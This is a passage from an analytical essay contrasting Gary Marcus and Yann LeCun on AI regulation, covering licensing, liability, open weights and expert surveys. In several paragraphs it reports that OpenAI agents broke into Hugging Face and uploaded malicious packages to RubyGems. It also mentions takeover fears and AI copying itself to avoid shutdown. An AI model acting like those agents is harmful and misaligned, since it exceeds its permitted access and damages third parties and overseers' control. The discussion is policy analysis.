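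LeCun opposed the bill on X. He argued that governments should regulate applications rather than the technology itself, and that developers would stop sharing models if the law held them responsible for what other people did with them. For example, the startup in the third row could remove the model's safeguards for a small sum, and the original company might be held responsible for the result, even though no company can foresee everything that thousands of strangers will do with its model.

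His prediction that the bill would stop open releases was too strong, at least for the models of that year. Llama 3.1, Meta's largest open model at the time, took about 3.8 × 10^25 operations to train, well under the bill's limit. A successor trained with three times as much computing would have crossed it. The bill also did not require a company to shut down copies it no longer controlled. It required reasonable care before release, and Meta could have argued that its tests met that standard. But a cautious lawyer might have advised against publishing a model when the company could neither monitor its users nor withdraw it.

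Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29, 2024. He objected that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, although smaller ones could be just as dangerous, and that it applied regardless of whether a company used a model in a risky setting. The first objection could justify a much broader law than SB 1047, while the second is close to LeCun's view.

Weaker laws followed. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, require large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, according to The Paypers. The law firm Morrison Foerster notes that Illinois's SB 315 adds yearly independent audits from 2028, but none of the three requires a license.

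On the main instruments, the two men compare as follows:

| Instrument | Marcus | LeCun |
|---|---|---|
| Licensing | Required for large launches, and the agency can take a product off the market | Against controls on developing basic models, but accepts rules for products |
| Tests before release | Outside scientists must approve a safety case | Welcomes common standards for testing |
| Liability | Companies pay for direct and indirect harm | Makers of basic models should not answer for what others build |
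| Open weights | Small research releases register, and large launches need approval | Basic models should be open, but the law should not require it |
| International body | A neutral global agency | Common standards among democracies, and shared training of an open model |

Marcus and LeCun come closest to agreeing on testing AI models. Marcus would make testing a condition of release and have outsiders judge the results, while LeCun has not said who should be able to stop a release if a model does badly.

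### Would a license protect the biggest companies?

LeCun's charge of regulatory capture rests on the fact that compliance takes a larger share of a small company's revenue. If a safety case and its audits cost $5 million, a company with $10 billion in revenue would spend 0.05% of it on them, while a startup with $20 million would spend 25%. A long review would hurt the startup even more, because a large company can earn money from its other products while it waits. Marcus also warned the Senate about rules that "only the big players" could afford to follow.

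How much damage licensing does depends on who needs a license. If the requirement begins at 100 million users, a startup pays nothing until it is very successful, and by then it can probably afford the review. Marcus was inconsistent about who should need one. In his written answers, he exempted small research projects from nearly everything, but he also asked for licenses on all deployed generative AI so that victims could trace harm. That second license would cost little if it were only a registration number, but it would do the damage LeCun fears if it required a full safety review.

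Open models make it hard to count users. Suppose 1,000 companies each build a program on the same free model, and each program has 200,000 users. The model then reaches 200 million people, but no single program comes near the limit, and Marcus's scheme has no rule for this case. A regulator could require a license from the original developer, who earns nothing from those users and may not know they exist. If it required no license, a system that 200 million people use would escape review.

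The companies' later actions count against the idea that they were all plotting to get regulated. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed SB 1047, although it spared their smaller rivals. In May 2025, two years after proposing licenses, Altman told another Senate committee that requiring government approval before a release would be disastrous. If the large companies had expected such rules to shut out competitors, they would have had reason to support them. They may still have wanted a friendly federal agency and disliked a state law that could put them in court, so this evidence does not rule out that Altman's 2023 proposal was meant to shut out competitors.

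An agency can also be too weak to regulate effectively. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who had spent most of his career in law enforcement, warned the witnesses that companies would "run circles" around a new regulator that lacked money and scientific expertise. Marcus wants independent scientists to supply the expertise, but they would need to be paid enough to turn down jobs at the companies whose models they review.

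Licensing could entrench large firms, but a high threshold for needing a license would prevent much of that harm. LeCun's argument is strongest against a license to *build* a model, because that would stop a small competitor before it had anything to sell.

### Can anyone take the weights back?

Once people have downloaded a model, its maker cannot withdraw it. Meta could take down the Galactica demo in an afternoon because it ran on Meta's computers. For a downloaded model, the company can only delete the original, publish a better version and ask websites to remove their copies. If a million people have the file and 99% of them delete it when asked, 10,000 copies remain, and the people most likely to keep one are those who want to use it for harm.

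LeCun told the committee that Meta had given the first Llama only to vetted researchers and had not allowed commercial use. He did not mention in that answer that the weights had leaked onto the internet within about a week despite these limits.

LeCun's argument about shared scrutiny works well for mistakes but badly for deliberate misuse. If a free medical model gives wrong doses, hospitals will want the correction and install it. If a model helps people write malicious software, a correction is useless because criminals will keep the old version. For misuse, LeCun relies on his argument that defenders will have good AI too, which is more convincing for ordinary hacking than for an attack that could kill thousands of people.

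LeCun also argued that the feared harm had not appeared, even though open language models had been available for three years by 2023. That was fair evidence about weak models, but we can infer little from it about models that can find unknown flaws in widely used software, as OpenAI's agents did in July 2026.

Marcus's gradual launches would work for a company that keeps its model on its own computers, because it can watch what happens after the launch and withdraw the model. A company that publishes the weights cannot recall them, so it must rely on tests before release. The case for outside review is therefore stronger for open models than for closed ones, although LeCun wants the basic open models to be free of such controls. Ding described a compromise in which a company lets outside researchers study a model at several stages of its training, before it decides how widely to share it.

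LeCun can reply that one country's caution achieves little if others publish equally capable models. He pointed out in Paris that many of the new Chinese models have open weights, and an American regulator can do nothing about those. This is a good argument against banning the release of a model when people can already download one just as powerful. It does not apply to the first model that can do something dangerous, because no equivalent is available to download yet. LeCun told the committee that not every model should be open, but he gave no rule for which should stay closed.

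## Which premises drive them apart

Marcus and LeCun agree about many of the things language models can't do. But a person's view of AI regulation also depends on assumptions about the harm, the companies and the law itself, and Marcus and LeCun disagree about nearly all of these. Other AI experts also share forecasts about what AI will be able to do but differ enormously about its dangers.

### When a regulation is worth having

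A simple test compares the harm a regulation prevents with what it costs. The regulation is worth having if

p × H × r > K

Here p is the chance of serious harm without the regulation, H is the size of the harm, r is the share of the expected harm that the regulation prevents, and K is the regulation's cost, in the same units as H.

Suppose both men put p at 5% and H at 100, so that each expects a loss of 5 if governments do nothing. They differ only about the regulation. All the figures are invented:

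| Opinion of the regulation | r | K | Harm prevented | Worth having? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It works fairly well and costs little (closer to Marcus) | 0.4 | 1 | 2 | Yes |
| It works badly and costs a lot (closer to LeCun) | 0.1 | 3 | 0.5 | No |

The regulation is worth having if the chance of harm is above 2.5% under the first set of figures, or above 30% under the second. Two people who agree on a chance between 2.5% and 30% can still disagree about the law if they use different figures.

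An opinion of AI's abilities affects this calculation in several ways, with opposing effects. A weak system makes more mistakes, which raises the chance of accidents, but it is also less useful to criminals. Holding back a technology that can't do much also sacrifices little. This is awkward for LeCun, because if language models are a dead end, a law that slows them down should have a small K. He can answer that such a law would also slow the research meant to replace them, but then his objection depends on how the law is written.

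People with opposite forecasts can also want the same laws. In November 2025, two groups published a joint essay in *Asterisk*, "Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology". One group had written *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI overtakes people within a few years. The other was Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who expect AI to change the world gradually, as electricity did, and think people will still outperform it in many jobs 50 years from now. Both groups wanted developers to disclose their safety measures, independent auditors to test models during training, and the law to protect whistleblowers better.

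Most of these measures are cheap, and a regulation with a small K passes the test for almost any p the two groups might believe. Their joint list does not include licenses or limits on open models, which would cost more.

The rule includes only one harm, while a real regulation affects many and may make some of them worse. It leaves out who loses and who benefits. It compares the regulation only with doing nothing, though a government might do better by helping hospitals improve their computer security. It also gives no weight to liberty and treats recoverable and irrecoverable losses alike.

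In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), Narayanan and Kapoor argue that nobody can properly estimate p, the probability of an AI catastrophe. Insurers can estimate the risk of a car crash from records of past crashes, and poker players can calculate odds because they know what is in the deck. Forecasters of AI catastrophe have neither kind of information, so they offer personal judgments, which often differ by orders of magnitude.

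Lohn (2026) argues in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* that a single number can also hide how little someone knows. One expert who says 25% may be claiming solid knowledge, with a quarter of the evidence pointing to catastrophe and three quarters against. Another may have almost no evidence, with 0.1% for catastrophe, 0.3% against, and ignorance making up the other 99.6%. The ratio is the same, so both say 25%. A government might act at once on the first estimate but would have good reason to fund research after hearing the second.

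### Harms, companies and warnings

Six premises do most of the work in separating Marcus from LeCun:

| Premise | Marcus | LeCun | What it changes in the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which harm counts | Misuse and failures of existing AI | Control of information by a few companies | p and H |
| Whether companies will fix faults | Not without legal pressure | Yes, if the engineers are competent | p |
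| How much warning there will be | Much of the harm is already here | Plenty, because progress is gradual | p |
| Who must prove their case | The company, before a large launch | Whoever wants to restrict research | Which estimate of p to use |
| What rules cost | Less than leaving AI unregulated | A lot, if they restrict research or access | K |
| Whether concentrated power is worse than misuse | Both are serious, and an agency could limit both | Concentrated power is worse | Whether r is positive |

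Marcus and LeCun are not far apart on the chance that AI will cause human extinction. LeCun puts it near zero, and Marcus at perhaps 3%. They differ more about which lesser harms call for legislation.

Experts give each of them some support on this question. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked 272 experts in late 2025 to rate 24 kinds of risk over the next five years. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and can then revise their answers. The panel rated five risks as most severe: dangerous capabilities, races between developers or states, weapons and cyberattacks, centralization of power, and false information. Marcus has long warned about cyberattacks and false information, and LeCun about centralized power.

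The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030 if governments and companies carried on as usual. The study's definition of catastrophe included financial damage of more than $100 billion, so a computer failure that did that much damage without killing anyone would count. The figures are averages of the experts' opinions, and the researchers caution that they are not measured frequencies.

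Events in the summer of 2026 supported Marcus more than LeCun on whether companies will fix their faults. In its safety framework, OpenAI promises to halt development of any model with "critical" hacking abilities until it has adequate safeguards. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* reports that, after the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI did not reply when asked whether the model responsible met that description. OpenAI later paused some of its training, as LeCun would expect, but for weeks outsiders could not tell whether the company thought its promise applied.

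Companies and outsiders can also disagree about whether anything went wrong. Futrelle (2026) reports in *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers* that security researchers found OpenAI's agents had uploaded about 2,000 malicious packages to RubyGems, a library of shared code. OpenAI confirmed that its agents had been there but called their actions "benign", a view that gives a company no reason to fix anything.

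The experts in the Delphi study thought AI users and the general public were the most vulnerable to harm, while developers and governments had the most responsibility for preventing it. This split also weakens the incentive to prevent harm, and liability laws like those Marcus wants would strengthen it.

LeCun's confidence depends on dangerous abilities appearing slowly enough for people to have warning and respond. Marcus thinks fraud and hacking are already out of hand, so he relies on this premise much less and does not have to predict when a more dangerous machine will arrive.

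AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, expects the opposite. Its *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* predicts that AI will begin improving itself within two to ten years, and that its abilities will then jump. Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators of the July break-in, wrote that the break-in felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". This is an impression, but Cotra had read the agents' messages.

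The warning also has to come early enough for people to act. Congress has not created the agency Marcus asked for in more than three years, so if the warning came only a year ahead, people would depend on the companies to respond on their own.

### Proof, cost and power

Marcus puts the burden of proof on the companies, while LeCun puts it on the people who fear human-level AI. This difference matters a lot when there is little evidence.

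Lohn shows how much this matters with the example of a six-sided die of which you have seen only three sides. One has a star, two are blank, and you know nothing about the rest. The chance of rolling a star is at least one in six, or 17%, but it could be as high as four in six, or 67%, because you can rule out a star on only two sides.

Suppose the star stands for serious harm, and a regulation is justified only if the chance of harm is above 50%. If the government has to prove danger, the unseen sides don't count as stars, and the chance of harm is 17%, which is too low to justify the regulation. If the company has to prove safety, the unseen sides do count as stars, and the chance is 67%, which is high enough. Two people looking at the same die can therefore disagree about the regulation without either making an error.

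Narayanan and Kapoor put most of the burden of justification on the government. In their 2025 essay, they write that a liberal state should not restrict people's freedom because of beliefs that reasonable people can reject. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), they ask for stronger justification when a measure addresses harm that nobody has yet demonstrated, restricts people who did not cause the harm, or bypasses normal lawmaking.

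Marcus's proposed license would restrict AI products before they had done any harm, though it would require an ordinary act of Congress. Whether it would restrict innocent companies depends on the kind of harm. If a chatbot gives a patient false advice, its maker is directly responsible, but if a criminal uses the chatbot to write phishing emails, the criminal is mostly to blame. Marcus can therefore justify the license more easily with his argument that AI is unreliable than with his argument that people can misuse it.

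Governments have sometimes restricted too much. Narayanan and Kapoor recall that the United States once controlled the export of encryption software because criminals might use it. Courts and officials eventually removed most of those limits, and the same technology now protects online banking. They also mention that Americans accepted more government surveillance after terrorists began using dynamite, so restrictions do sometimes last. Neither case is enough to decide what to do about AI, and the encryption case differs from AI because sellers did not have to worry that their software would break into someone else's computer by itself.

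The July break-in also provided evidence that restrictions meant to stop attackers can hinder their victims. Forlini (2026) reports in *Hugging Face turns to Chinese open source AI* that guardrails on American models hampered the company's defense during the attack, so it turned to Chinese open models. According to Platformer, the Trump administration had made limits on hacking abilities a condition of releasing the American models.

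This is good evidence for LeCun's view that limits on access have a high K, but nobody knows how many attacks the same limits prevented. It also has little bearing on liability or safety reviews, because neither would have stopped Hugging Face from using a model. Platformer accepts the case for giving defenders open models, but adds that a freely available model as good at hacking as the best closed ones might help attackers more than defenders.

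The benefit of restricting access may also be short-lived. Narayanan and Kapoor estimated in May 2026 that the best models anyone could obtain were at most a few months behind the leading closed ones. They would rather focus on what they call resilience, such as better screening of orders for synthetic DNA and security testing for schools, hospitals and power grids. The two approaches can work together, however. A three-month delay prevents little unless someone uses the time, but it might be long enough for a power company to repair a flaw.

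Concentrated power is the hardest of the six premises to fit into the decision rule, because a regulation can reduce one harm and increase another. If only a few companies may run powerful models, governments can watch them more easily, but those companies also gain power over everyone else. Here is an invented example:

| Harm | Expected loss without the regulation | Effect of the regulation | Change in expected loss |
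|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse of AI | 5 | Reduces it by 40% | −2 |
| Concentrated power | 8 | Increases it by 25% | +2 |

The regulation has no net benefit, even before subtracting its cost. If concentrated power were half as bad, the regulation would be worth up to 1. Saeri and colleagues ranked neither of these two dangers clearly above the other. Their experts still gave each a greater than 10% chance of catastrophe after "pragmatic mitigations", or realistic steps to reduce the risks.

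LeCun seems to trust companies to make AI safe but not to control information. This makes sense if he thinks companies make money by selling safe products but not by sharing control of knowledge. Marcus doesn't trust them with either and relies on an agency to restrain them, so he has to hope that the companies won't capture the agency and that whichever government is in power will appoint competent people to it.

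Changing one premise would not be enough to make them agree. If LeCun distrusted the companies as much as Marcus does, he would have a reason to want outsiders to test their models, but he would still oppose a license that left only a few companies in control of those models. If Marcus decided that companies could fix their own faults, he would lose much of his case for licensing but would still worry about criminals.

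### Where other thinkers stand

The table near the beginning put LeCun among people who dismiss serious harm from AI. That is accurate for loss of control, but he takes concentrated power very seriously. A better table separates the two kinds of harm:

| Who | Doubts that present methods lead to human-level AI? | Fears loss of control? | Fears other serious harm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gary Marcus | Yes | Somewhat, but thinks extinction unlikely | Yes, misuse and unreliable products |
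| Yann LeCun | Yes | No | Yes, control by a few companies |
| Emily Bender and Timnit Gebru | Yes | No | Yes, bias and exploitation |
| Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor | Mostly | A little | Yes, inequality and concentrated power |
| Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio | Much less | Yes | Yes, including misuse |
| Marc Andreessen | No | No | Mainly that rules will slow AI down |

Bender, a linguist, and Gebru, a computer scientist, co-wrote "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" (2021). The title refers to their view that language models stitch words together without understanding them. Like Marcus, they think such systems do harm now and want governments to act. Marcus signed the 2023 letter calling for a pause, but they rejected it because they thought its talk of hypothetical powerful minds distracted people from what companies were already doing.

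Narayanan and Kapoor are closer to LeCun on policy, since they oppose licenses for building models and want powerful AI to be widely available. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a slide presentation with the same title as their essay, Narayanan expects AI's transformative effects to take decades. On how well prepared people are for catastrophic risks, he writes that "we have work to do but we're on track". LeCun would probably agree, but Narayanan and Kapoor are less confident than he is. They and the *AI 2027* team jointly said that nobody has solved alignment and that people should treat every AI system as possibly misaligned.

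The writer Derek Thompson agrees with Narayanan and Kapoor that AI has so far affected jobs and growth much as earlier technologies did. Yet he fears cyberattacks and biological weapons enough to consider stopping companies from selling dangerous products. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that the questions of AI's economic effects and its dangers have different answers because an attacker doesn't have to wait for businesses to adopt a technology. That is also a good reason not to treat slow economic change as evidence of safety.

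Hinton and Bengio take AI's abilities seriously and are afraid of it. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) lists estimates of the chance that AI destroys humanity, with LeCun at 0%, Hinton at about 50% and Eliezer Yudkowsky at almost 100%. Andreessen, a technology investor, also expects AI to have enormous abilities. In his 2023 essay "Why AI Will Save the World", he promised a patient AI tutor for every child but dismissed the idea that AI would decide to kill people.

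Knowing that someone doubts language models, then, does not reveal whether that person fears AI, or what laws he or she wants.

### What studies of experts found

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* (2024) describes eight weeks of discussion in the spring of 2023 between eleven people who were worried about AI and eleven skeptics. Everyone in the worried group was a specialist, and nine of the skeptics were superforecasters.

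Both groups expected powerful AI, which the study defined as AI that outperforms people at more than 95% of economically relevant kinds of mental work. The typical skeptic gave it a 90% chance of arriving by 2100, and the typical worried participant 88%. But their estimates of the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by then were very different:

| Group | Median estimate at the start | Median estimate at the end |
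|---|---|---|
| Worried specialists | 25% | 20% |
| Skeptics | 0.10% | 0.12% |

The skeptics spent a median of 80 hours on the project, and the worried specialists 31. After their discussions, the worried group's estimate was still more than 160 times as high as the skeptics'. Misunderstanding is unlikely to explain the gap, because each group could summarize the other's arguments well.

The worried group and the skeptics disagreed about how quickly AI would go far beyond human abilities, how often it would develop dangerous goals, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond. The first is a forecast about capabilities, so views on what AI will be able to do account for part of the disagreement. The worried group's median forecast for when AI would replace people as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the skeptics' was 2450. Like the skeptics, LeCun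 expects very capable machines and a long time to adapt to them.

The skeptics were also less impressed by theoretical arguments with many steps. They said their minds would be changed by real demonstrations, such as a finding that AI could copy itself and avoid being shut down. The Hugging Face break-in was a related demonstration, so it would be interesting to ask them again.

The study shows what divided these 22 people, but not how common each view is, because the researchers chose participants who disagreed. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project, and people in the effective altruism movement recommended the worried specialists.

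Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 people who worked in AI or had studied it at graduate level. Only 27% agreed that existing methods can produce artificial general intelligence, which the survey defined as AI better at science and engineering research than the best human scientists. But 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks.

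At least half of the respondents must have wanted researchers to be concerned without agreeing that existing methods are enough, since 77% agreed with the first statement and 27% with the second. Marcus's combination of doubt and worry is therefore common. However, agreeing that researchers should be concerned did not commit respondents to much. 43% agreed that catastrophic risks are generally overstated, so at least a fifth must have agreed with both that statement and the one about concern.

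The two kinds of doubt are logically separate, but they tended to go together in some groups. On a scale from 1 to 5, AI safety researchers gave an average of 3.57 to the claim that existing methods can produce general intelligence, compared with 2.40 among academics. The safety researchers were also much less likely to think that the risks were overstated.

Field suggests that some skeptics don't know the arguments. Only 21% of survey respondents knew the term "instrumental convergence" well or fairly well, and those who knew it better were somewhat less likely to call the risks overstated. But the correlation was only −0.23, so familiarity accounted for about 5% of the variation in answers. LeCun is a clear exception, since he knew the argument well enough to debate it with Stuart Russell.

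Only about one in ten of the people Field contacted responded, and people with strong feelings about AI safety may have been more likely to reply. The sample included only about ten safety researchers, most of them from a fellowship program that Field had also joined. The survey predates the mathematical results of 2026, which could have changed some opinions about existing methods.

The newest study, *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2025), used language models to break down arguments from interviews in 493 episodes of Lex Fridman's podcast. It compared optimistic and pessimistic arguments about existential risk to find the disagreements that did not depend on any other. About 40% of these concerned cause and effect, 26% the future, 19% current facts, and only 11% values.

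One of their examples compares LeCun with Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who thinks it is impossible to control superintelligence permanently. Both consider human extinction unacceptable, but they disagree about whether AI will improve slowly enough for safety measures to keep up. They also disagree about whether good AI systems could help people recover from a disaster, because Yampolskiy thinks there would be no second chance.

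This matches what the forecasters found and suggests that evidence could eventually narrow the dispute. But podcast guests choose which arguments to make, and the language models may have missed values that nobody stated. The result also concerns danger more than law, and people who agreed about every cause and forecast could still disagree about who should have to prove their case.

### Does money explain it?

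Both men have accused opponents of arguing from self-interest, and both have interests at stake themselves. LeCun worked for Meta and now has investors to satisfy at AMI Labs, while Marcus has founded companies, written popular books and built a newsletter.

Motives are a weak guide to whether a claim is true. The Platformer column rejects the theory that the Hugging Face break-in was a marketing stunt, pointing out that people who deny climate change also accuse scientists of being motivated by money. The column discloses that its author's fiancé works at Anthropic, which may lead a reader to check its argument more carefully but doesn't change the fact that the break-in happened.

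One way to test the theory is to ask what each man would have said if interest explained everything:

| Position | What interest alone would predict | What he did |
|---|---|---|
| LeCun at Meta | Praise language models and open weights, oppose liability | Criticized language models, defended open weights and opposed liability for their makers |
| LeCun at AMI Labs | Criticize language models and welcome limits on rivals that sell them | Criticized language models but opposed limits on access to Anthropic's |
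| Marcus as a founder of AI companies | Promote the industry and ask for light rules | Criticized its main method and asked for licenses |
| Marcus as an author and newsletter writer | Predict the worst and concede nothing | Called extinction unlikely and the Riemann proof "amazing" |

At Meta, LeCun's opinions about openness and regulation suited his employer, so his statements from those years can't show whether he was sincere. His opinion of language models is better evidence. Meta was investing heavily in them, yet he told students who wanted to build the next generation of AI not to work on them, according to The Decoder's *Meta AI chief scientist LeCun's latest comment reveals deep industry split*. His praise for Galactica, a Meta language model, is more consistent with the view that his employer's interests shaped his opinions.

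Leaving Meta has changed little about what LeCun says about risk. While still there, he called Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, "deluded about the dangers and power of current AI systems". In October 2026, almost a year after his break with Meta, he again called Amodei deluded. If he had only been repeating Meta's position, he could have dropped it when he left. As the head of a rival company, he could also have said that language models were too dangerous to sell.

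This is not conclusive, because people choose employers who suit their opinions, and a young research company also benefits from light regulation. When he said in 2022 that language models were not enough, he was criticizing something his employer was building. His company now needs investors to believe that claim, so his making it is weaker evidence than it was then.

Marcus has not changed his position as clearly. Selling his first company to Uber did not soften his criticism of deep learning, the industry's main method, and he published his long critique of it soon afterwards. His doubts also began long before his newsletter.

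Self-interest may have more influence on Marcus's tone. People who subscribe to a critic's newsletter want criticism, and a critic who often admitted being wrong might lose some of them. When he asked the Senate for money to make AI more trustworthy, his own neurosymbolic approach was an obvious candidate for some of it. But if he wanted attention above all, he could have predicted human extinction, and he has mostly played down that risk.

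Financial interest is also a poor explanation for the two men's disagreement about policy. Both have put their reputations, and at times their companies, behind alternatives to language models, so both would gain if governments and investors lost faith in the companies that sell language models. That shared interest might explain why they criticize the same technology, but it can't explain why only Marcus wants it licensed.
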